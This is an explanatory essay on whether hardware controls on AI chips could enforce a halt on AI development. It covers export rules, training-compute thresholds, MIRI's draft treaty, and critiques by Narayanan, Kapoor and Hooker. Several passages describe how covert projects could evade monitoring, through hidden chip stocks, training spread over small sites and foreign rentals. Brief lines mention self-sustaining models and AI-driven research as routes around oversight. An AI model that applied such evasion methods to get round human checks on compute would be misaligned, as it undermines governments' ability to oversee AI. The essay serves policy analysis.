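# Controlling AI Chip Clusters: Can Hardware Restrictions Be Enforced Against Secret Redevelopment?

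## What hardware controls restrict, and what would count as stopping AI development

Hardware controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are laws, treaties and physical measures that act on the computer chips behind AI systems, rather than on the software or the people who write it. Mild versions already exist. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and the European Union and California now impose legal duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to build an AI model. Proposals to slow or halt AI development go further. They would cap the size of the largest computations, require inspections of data centres, or have governments disable the machines. Specialists call all of these measures "compute governance", where "compute" means computing power. It is unclear whether any of them would stop a state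 or company from rebuilding in secret.

### Chips, clusters and the size of a training run

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or a GPU (after the graphics processors it descends from), does the same simple arithmetic many times in parallel. One chip is of little use for the largest models, so developers link thousands into a cluster that can work on a single task. They generally keep the cluster in one building because sending data between distant chips slows the work.

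Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model. The developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question. A training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but models produce a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that most AI computing capacity goes to inference. Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90% of its own workload. Restricting training is difficult because both jobs use largely the same hardware, so a country with many chips serving customers could also use them to train new models. A ban on new training would also leave every existing model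 running.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. (The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the EU AI Act's fussier wording, "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", floating point being the usual way computers store real numbers.) Total FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its rated speed. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. A cluster of 10,000 H100s then does

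10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.40 = 3.96 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

and over the 31.5 million seconds of a year it does

3.96 × 10¹⁸ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Even lawyers who write about the subject can confuse total operations with operations per second. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the American and European thresholds in operations per second. At 10²⁶ operations per second, the American threshold would describe a machine of about 100 billion H100s.

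Analysts add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which also affect how well a cluster trains models, so two stocks with the same H100e total may not be equally useful.

### Why chips are the favoured point of control

Controlling chips makes sense only if computing power matters a great deal to what AI can do. The evidence for this is strong for the largest general-purpose models. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers got most of the growth by spending more and building larger clusters. They kept spending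 because a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute rises, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Specialised systems can need far less compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which outdid human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A control that targets enormous clusters would miss a dangerous system of that size.

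Where compute does matter, the usual case for chips rests on three properties, and the literature's words for them are detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Large clusters are detectable because they take up a lot of space, give off a lot of heat and use a lot of power. Nvidia's eight-chip systems draw 10.2 kilowatts each, so the 10,000 chips in the example need nearly 13 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. The largest facilities cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, although they knew of no one who had done so with an AI supercomputer. They also acknowledge that an observer who finds a data centre still does not know what it is computing.

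Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. Code, data and research papers are harder to control because anyone who has downloaded them can copy them for free, and deleting the original leaves those copies in place. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example. The weights of a trained model are also a file that can be copied. A government can therefore confiscate a cluster while the training methods, and perhaps the trained model, remain in circulation.

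Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. There is no comparable unit for researchers' talent, and a free society has good reasons not to track it. Chips are also easier to control because few firms make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's most advanced AI chips at about 90%.

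This argument holds for clusters that companies build when they have no reason to hide them. Developers choose one large site because it is cheaper and faster, but one who feared discovery could accept a slower and more expensive arrangement. The three properties therefore make evasion slower and more expensive, and much of the disagreement about hardware controls is about how much. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, complains that policy writers have mostly relied on these properties without asking whether engineers can build the devices their proposals require, what those devices would cost, and what kind of adversary they would have to withstand.

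### Kinds of measure, and what a secret project needs

A government might control AI hardware in three distinct ways: by restricting the supply of chips, by monitoring their use, and by destroying or disabling clusters.

Supply restrictions apply to newly made chips, not to chips that buyers already own. The main example is the American export rules of October 2022, which the government revised a year later. They cover chips and the machines and software for making them.

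Monitoring includes requirements to report large training runs, identity checks on cloud customers, and meters on the chips themselves. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function and distinguishes monitoring (seeing what the chips are doing) from verification (proving that a party's claims about them are true) and enforcement (constraining or penalising a party that breaks the rules). Cloud companies' billing records already show who used how many chips and for how long, which works well enough where the company cooperates. Rival states would want proof that does not depend on goodwill, but the devices that could provide it, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chip, are among the least developed on Ansari's list. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what developing them would take, and these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

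Destroying or disabling clusters removes existing capacity. A government could seize chips, destroy them, or require a lock that an authority can activate remotely. A less drastic option, which Heim and colleagues call speculative, would let a large training run start only after several parties had consented digitally, much as the locks on some nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person.

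A covert project is AI development that its owner hides from the authority or treaty partners entitled to know about it. Such a project needs chips, knowledge and time. The chips can come from the stock or the flow. A project with access to a large enough hidden stock doesn't need a factory, while one that has lost its stock must buy, smuggle or manufacture chips. Knowledge means training methods, engineers who have used them and, if the project can get one, a copy of an existing model to start from. The project also needs enough time to gather the chips, power them and finish training before somebody notices and acts.

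Each kind of control restricts a different requirement for AI development. Export bans reduce the supply of new chips, destruction removes existing ones, and monitoring reduces the time available for development. None of them removes engineers' knowledge of how to use a new cluster, so destroying chips once, however thoroughly, only delays development until the hardware can be replaced.

### Training thresholds in law and in proposals

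Any rule about training has to specify which runs it covers. Lawmakers have so far done this with training thresholds, measured in total FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long the example cluster, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, would take to reach each threshold.

| Instrument | Threshold (total FLOP) | Consequence | Status | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government and share safety-test results | Revoked January 2025 | 292 days |
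| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 | 292 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with added safety duties | Applicable since 2 August 2025 | 29 days |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁴; 10²³ for fine-tuning an existing model | Prohibition | Proposal only | 3 days |

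Only the treaty draft would forbid anything. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares it with the enacted rules and notes that the draft would also require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100 equivalents (H100e). At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

The American order also required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that was connected by fast internal links and could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at rated speed. That duty lapsed when the order was revoked. Neither Article 51 nor SB 53 replaces it, since both apply to models. Congress had still passed no federal AI law in October 2026, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted.

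California's statute is more carefully drafted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its starting date, and the details here come from the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A developer must count the computation used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), so splitting the work into stages does not bring the total below the threshold. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify that a given model falls under them.

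In Europe the threshold took effect in August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. It was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can, and may have to, change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary rule, when algorithms or hardware improve. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues counted three or four models above the European threshold, and no publicly known model had then reached 10²⁶. By the end of November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was opposing a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ because, he said, leading models stood near 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure deserves some caution because it is a round number and he was arguing against the threshold.

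For a secret project, the level at which a threshold is set matters less than who checks compliance. Ansari finds that both the European and American rules depend on figures that developers report about themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of confirming those figures or finding undeclared runs. The current thresholds therefore classify developers who come forward but provide no way to catch one who doesn't.

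### A scale for "durably stop"

A control can delay AI development for a long time without ending it, so "durably stop" is best treated as a scale. The low end is a delay of months, in which a project loses its cluster or supplier, replaces the chips from stocks elsewhere and continues. The middle is a delay of years, in which the project can't get enough chips from existing stocks and must wait for new factories or for methods that need fewer chips. The high end is an indefinite halt, in which every attempt fails for as long as governments keep enforcing the controls.

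The delay is how much later a covert project would reach a given capability with the controls than without them. Heim and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative capability, and what counts as success depends on which one the controls are meant to limit. Controls that keep a rival two years behind succeed if the worry is that the rival will take the lead, but they only postpone the danger if the worry is a particular capability that would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

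To stop a single attempt, an enforcer has to be quicker than the project:

time to detect + time to respond < time to assemble the chips + time to train.

The example cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. If inspectors first learned of it on the day training began, and their government then took two months to agree on a response, they would be too late. They would have had plenty of time if they had noticed the chips being gathered a year earlier. Slow assembly therefore favours the enforcer, unless the project can hide it.

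An indefinite halt requires the enforcer to stop every secret project in time. If, for illustration, there were a 5% chance each year that at least one project succeeded, the halt would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. At 1% a year, those chances would be about 90% and 82%. Nobody knows the real rate, and it would change over time. Cheaper chips and more efficient training methods would raise it, while better detection and the loss of old chips would lower it.

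## The case that a halt can be enforced through chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. Its staff want governments to prevent this largely by controlling chips, and they have drafted a treaty for governments to sign. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its fifteen articles and defend each one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In November 2025 they believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they also said that the political will did not exist and that further advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

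Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The two would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body beneath it would coordinate inspections and revise the numerical limits. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. That could take decades, so the controls would have to withstand many attempts to evade them.

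### Limits on training

The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and lets anyone train below 10²² FLOP without approval. For runs in between, a developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can examine the model partway through and pause the run. The technical body could grant exemptions, for example for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

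The ban's threshold is a little below the training compute that leading developers were already using in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for instance, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they use compute as a proxy and leave a margin for better training methods.

The lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for fine-tuning is meant for models that already exist. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it could stop people from making large improvements to the models.

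### Registering and gathering the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100e, register it and place it in a declared site that inspectors can visit. A large data centre could stay where it was and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. They would also have to count broken chips as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so a government could not account for missing chips by saying they had failed.

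Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total. They make this point against some compute governance plans, which track only new chips on the grounds that these will soon outnumber the old ones.

They chose 16 H100e partly because that number fits the training limits. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. The table gives their times for other cluster sizes and their opinion of how hard each cluster would be to find.

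| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Becoming quite difficult |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 H100e are the difficult case. The drafters doubt that governments could easily find them, yet a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run in between twelve days and four months. They suggest that countries could register the largest clusters first instead of setting a single 120-day deadline. An appendix gives a schedule of day 1 for clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, day 10 for 1,000, day 100 for 100, and the second year for 16. Each deadline from day 10 onwards comes at about the time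 a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run. The drafters acknowledge that a staged schedule gives a government more opportunity to hide chips.

### Counting new chips and watching the registered ones

Inspectors would monitor each new chip from manufacture through testing, packaging, sale and installation. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap annual production, so that no member built up a large stock and then left.

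This part of the plan suits inspectors best because so few companies are involved. Besides the chipmaker TSMC, they include the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In a 2026 post defending the draft, MIRI suggests that inspectors could use cameras and spot checks to count components at each stage and confirm that the factory disposed of defective ones. MIRI says China's emerging domestic supply chain complicates monitoring, but still considers it quite feasible.

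Inspectors would then need to know what the registered chips were doing. They could have the owner switch the chips off and check that they stayed off. This is possible with today's technology, but it gives up all the benefits of using the chips. On-chip devices that recognise training would disrupt users much less, but Scher and colleagues expect a sufficiently secure version to take two to five years to develop. In the meantime, inspectors could rerun a sample of declared jobs on hardware they trust, or require slow network links between chips, since training needs far more communication than inference. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, published in March 2026, concedes that such indirect checks are hard to make reliable against a determined cheat. It also notes that close monitoring of large data centres would encourage cheats to spread their training across small ones.

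If the technical body can't tell whether chips are doing something forbidden, the draft requires the owner to power them off.

The drafters considered destroying the chips instead. That would lengthen "breakout time", the interval between a country's decision to build superintelligence and its success, because the country would first have to make new chips. They think rebuilding the necessary infrastructure might take a decade or more. They nevertheless keep the chips, partly so that people can go on using existing AI models and partly to give countries a reason to join, since non-members would have no right to buy chips. But a government that openly broke the treaty would already have its hardware installed and running, so the plan would then depend on how fast the other members responded.

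### Limits on research

A fixed compute limit becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission.

The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on training outside monitored sites and on alternatives to machine learning. It would also restrict the design of better AI chips and improvements in how factories make them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

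Enforcement would focus on people. American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they live and work, and place auditors in companies that used to do AI research. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the critical group probably numbers in the hundreds. MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important people stopped, algorithmic progress would slow to perhaps a third of its current rate.

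This is also the least finished part of the plan. MIRI admits that it has no good working definition of restricted research and has not settled on a way to verify the restrictions. It also can't rely on chip controls to restrict research, because early evidence indicates that many past innovations needed very few chips. The list of approved methods would help somewhat, because a researcher who tried a new method at scale on monitored chips would have to show inspectors the code. A researcher with hidden chips could avoid this inspection.

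### Inspections and penalties

Members' intelligence agencies would keep watching one another, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. With credible evidence against a site, the Council could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

These "challenge inspections" require consensus on the Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. As drafted, the plan would apparently let either country block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence and the threat of acting on it. This is a serious gap, because the plan's hardest task is to reassure these two governments about each other.

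A country under suspicion has five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose further monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its registered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

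### The argument as premises

The case for this design can be set out in five premises.

1. A project that could build superintelligence needs many AI chips.
2. Governments can find most of the chips that already exist.
3. Inspectors can count new chips at the factory and follow them to declared sites.
4. Chips that escape monitoring wear out, so the hidden stock shrinks.
5. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would accept intrusive checks and punish breaches.

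The first four are technical and the fifth is political, although the second is partly political too, because a government has to search honestly or outsiders have to be able to tell when it hasn't. MIRI deliberately separates the technical questions from the political ones. It asks whether verification would work if governments tried it, and it expects governments to become willing if their leaders come to share its view of the danger.

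The third premise is the best supported, for the reasons already given. MIRI expects inspectors to account for effectively all new chips once monitoring is in place, but only for the vast majority of existing chips.

The fourth is weaker than it looks. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long chips last. Scher and colleagues say that their life cycle is typically a few years, but that may be how long owners keep them rather than how long they work. Better methods would also make each remaining chip more useful. If, for example, a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year while methods improved threefold, the hidden stock would be 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times as useful after one year. At that rate of improvement, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail each year to keep the stock's usefulness constant.

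The first premise has the same weakness, since a project also needs fewer chips as methods improve. Without effective limits on research, a halt might last a year or two, but it could not last for decades unless algorithmic progress slowed for some other reason.

### The charge that states would cheat

A common objection to the draft is that governments would sign it and carry on in secret. MIRI answers a version of this objection, that China always breaks its word, by saying that the draft relies on verification to catch cheating and enforcement to deter it, rather than on trust.

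MIRI guesses that verification would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e, either because owners hid AI chips before the treaty began or because they pooled other hardware, such as gaming processors. Even 10,000 H100e in one cluster would cross the 10²⁴ limit in 1.2 days. Crossing it would not by itself produce superintelligence, because the drafters set the limit below the level they considered dangerous. MIRI thinks the hidden stock could probably be kept small enough not to be a major concern, but it says that this is hard to predict, and its fiftyfold range is too wide to settle the question.

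MIRI describes a situation it calls "verification at gunpoint", in which governments that feared extinction would spend billions of dollars on better checks if the first ones proved inadequate. They would also threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that could not prove its compliance. MIRI's argument depends on leaders already agreeing with it about the danger, and real governments might not carry out such a threat.

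Even if leaders were alarmed, the reasoning holds only if enough of them thought nobody could control superintelligence. A leader who thought his own scientists could control it would have a strong reason to hide some chips. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory because they think everyone loses a race to superintelligence. But a mistaken belief can motivate a secret project as well as a correct one can, and they accept this elsewhere when they say that the threat of force must deter governments that wrongly expect to benefit.

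The same problem arises with groups that would never sign. A commenter on the post asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which would have money, experience of evading governments and a supply of chips that no longer had a legal use. The author replied that the chips would still have legal buyers, because inference on existing models would remain legal. He added that few people know how to develop leading models and that governments would treat smuggling to such a group as they now treat the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He still called the problem "non-trivial".

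It is also hard to know how far a hidden project might have got. Some people have suggested to MIRI that the international authorities estimate this by running a closely supervised project with as many chips as they believe to be missing. MIRI is undecided. Such a project would resemble the test attacks that security teams make on their own systems, but it might also bring about what the treaty is supposed to prevent.

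MIRI's reply makes its largest concession about AI systems that do AI research. The author wrote that, as far as he knew, such systems were not yet good enough to drive progress. If they became good enough, watching a few hundred people would no longer suffice, because a hidden cluster could supply researchers as well as computing power. MIRI gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

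### Barnett's argument that the option is disappearing

MIRI concludes that the main obstacle to verification is a lack of political will rather than physical impossibility, "at least for now". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how long this will remain true. Barnett works at MIRI and helped to write the draft, so his paper is better read as extending MIRI's case than as independent support for it.

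Barnett asks whether governments could still impose a halt if they came to want one. He identifies fifteen developments that could prevent this, sorts them into four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of the monitoring of registered chips |
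| Training thresholds that stop working | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods, or more computation at the inference stage | Training spread over many sites; failure of research limits | None |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | Their development; their release; the release of models that can keep themselves running | None | None |
| Loss of political feasibility | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

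None of the five developments he calls almost impossible to reverse is in the hardware group, since governments can confiscate chips but not training methods. (In the text Barnett is gloomier about hardware than in his table, and says that its widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.)

In the third group, Barnett counts as dangerous any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. Once a developer has trained such a model, controlling training is no longer enough. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few can run the finished model, so inspectors would have to search for far smaller clusters. The developer could offer to delete the model, but rivals could not confirm that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which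 fits on a portable drive, and training leaves copies on many machines.

By contrast, Barnett rates three of the five political obstacles as reversible, including governments' refusal to accept inspections. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive checks on their nuclear forces while deeply distrusting each other. This is consistent with MIRI's view that leaders could change their minds quickly if they were frightened enough. Barnett worries that by then they would no longer have the technical means to act on their fear.

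He cannot say when that would happen. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance that a model will be dangerous, so governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He concludes that they should act early. His argument shows how the option could disappear, and the trends he cites support this, but he doesn't establish how much time is left.

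Barnett's recommendations stop well short of a halt. New chips would work only if they could securely report their location, and small buyers would rent computing power from large data centres rather than own chips. Governments would keep chipmaking equipment in as few countries as possible, fund research on monitoring devices, and require AI developers to report their models' capabilities and their stocks of hardware. The United States and China would begin to tell each other where their main data centres are. Someone who rejects MIRI's estimate of the danger could still support most of this because, he says, slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same tools as stopping it.

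However, none of these measures would restrain algorithmic progress, even though he considers it almost impossible to reverse. He cites published estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the higher rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over a year.

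## The case that hardware controls delay development but cannot stop it

Many people who work on compute governance never expected chip controls to work for decades. They accept, as Barnett does, that training methods survive when chips are confiscated. Some support controls anyway because they think a delay is useful. Others think a policy that can only delay does more harm than good, and would rather prepare society for AI that many people will have.

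### What supporters want the time for

Sastry and colleagues expect better methods and cheaper hardware to erode many hardware controls over time. They also expect buyers who are denied chips to smuggle them, rent them abroad or link up weaker ones. They don't recommend a slowdown in AI development, and the nineteen authors disagree about which measures governments should adopt, if any. But they give several reasons someone might want a slowdown: AI companies may not be secure enough to stop a terrorist group or a hostile state from stealing their models, safety research may be falling behind, or society may be unprepared for what is coming.

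The argument for early warning is that as long as bigger training runs produce better models, leading the field will take more and more compute, even as matching older capabilities takes less. New capabilities should therefore appear first among the few developers with the largest clusters. A government that watches those clusters could learn of a dangerous capability before others can reproduce it with much less compute, and could use the interval to build defences. This only works if the government can see the leading developers, because a covert project that had pulled ahead would give no warning.

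Sastry and colleagues sketch a "compute reserve" that would slow all developers at once. One government, or several together, would buy most of the leading AI chips at market price and release them at a chosen rate. In their example, officials review the evidence every six months, decide that progress is a little too fast, and fill only half of each order until the next review. Unlike a simple cap on production, the reserve would preserve chipmakers' income and their incentive to build factories. But it would need a great deal of public money, and its chips would lose value in storage.

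American export controls have the narrower aim of slowing China. Slowing China creates time for safety work only if the leading developer uses its lead for that instead of getting further ahead. A developer two years ahead of its rivals could pause development for up to two years to make its systems safer without being overtaken.

### How much time the controls have bought

The United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, which gives some evidence on whether hardware controls can stop development or only delay it. The 2022 ban covered sales to China, so Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere, mainly in Southeast Asia. In a December 2026 column, *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller credits the ban with helping American companies lead the industry and calls the rental market its main loophole. Since 19 November,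 data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply Chinese clients with significant computing power.

By various estimates, Chinese companies were renting between a fifth and nearly a third of their AI computing power abroad. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this rented capacity would have grown from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, the developer Zhipu had planned to release a new model in November but might now have to wait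 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These reports appeared within weeks of the rule, and a company that is behind schedule has an obvious reason to blame Washington. If the reports are right, the rule's immediate effect on one developer is a delay of some months.

Supporters of the controls usually estimate longer delays because they count chips. In December 2025, when the Trump administration was planning to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. But McGuire also thinks that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms and electricity. These can partly make up for a shortage of chips, so a country that is years behind in chips can be only months behind in models.

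The loophole may explain some of the difference. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had probably trained part of its K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. If it did, controls with fewer loopholes would delay Chinese developers more than the small gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 suggests. The next year or two should show how much more.

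### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest argument against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They consider catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero.

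They object to "nonproliferation", their word for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on chips, licences to build models, and bans on publishing weights. They think such policies are infeasible because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training is insignificant to a state. They add that this cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to get the same result.

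They also think these policies do harm. With fewer suppliers, many products would depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. Only staff at a few companies would have the access that safety research requires. If a model's weights leaked, or a rival caught up, a country that had relied on restriction would have few other defences.

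People who make this case would have governments invest in resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm whatever its source. Examples include screening orders for synthetic biological material, protecting hospitals and power grids against hacking, and building early-warning systems. These measures would also help against dangers unrelated to AI, and they don't depend on controlling who has AI.

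Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimates that publicly available AI trails the leading systems by "at most a few months, not years", because developers publish weights and sell access to their best models. They call export controls on chips "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree, but they object to expecting such controls to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. For that, they say, governments would also have to license new models and restrict published weights, and demands for further powers would probably follow.

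They say that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons depend on. Sastry and colleagues, however, compare chips to uranium because both are hard to produce and possible to monitor. They admit that the comparison is inexact, since a chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself. Each side is right about a different stage of AI development. Chip controls can do little to contain a model whose weights are already public, but they may still affect who can train its successor.

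The figure of a few months also reflects conditions in which the leading developers keep advancing and sharing what they make. It is strong evidence against a policy that holds back one country while companies elsewhere publish their weights. It is much weaker evidence against MIRI's treaty, which would stop the leaders too and so leave no new work to copy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation "might help to contain a superintelligence". Their disagreement with MIRI is therefore less about chips than about whether superintelligence is a realistic danger.

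They don't think probabilities can settle that. Insurers can estimate car accident risk from past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a halt, though accepting it would also stop a government from acting early on a real but disputed danger.

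Resilience also takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are badly defended, and that the American government has been slow to help them. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. If hardening a hospital system takes three years, a delay must last years rather than months to help much. Controls and resilience conflict mainly where controls take attention and money from defence, or keep good models from defenders who would use them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that controls do both, but they argue from general principles and past technologies rather than measurements.

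### Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that total training FLOP is a good measure of how dangerous a model is and concludes that the thresholds in American and European policy are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

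Part of her evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (weights), easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation while a model answers questions can all improve results without a larger training run. She also finds that researchers have been bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

The comparison of parameters is weaker evidence than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. Her wider point still holds, and Ansari calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance.

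Fixed thresholds also have the practical problem of covering more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A rule written for a handful of companies would then cover a large part of the industry.

Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a set percentage of new models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. This would suit a reporting law but not a ban, because the threshold would rise as models grew, whereas the treaty drafters need one that falls as methods improve. Because a model's abilities are hard to predict, Hooker distrusts any fixed threshold, while the drafters set theirs low.

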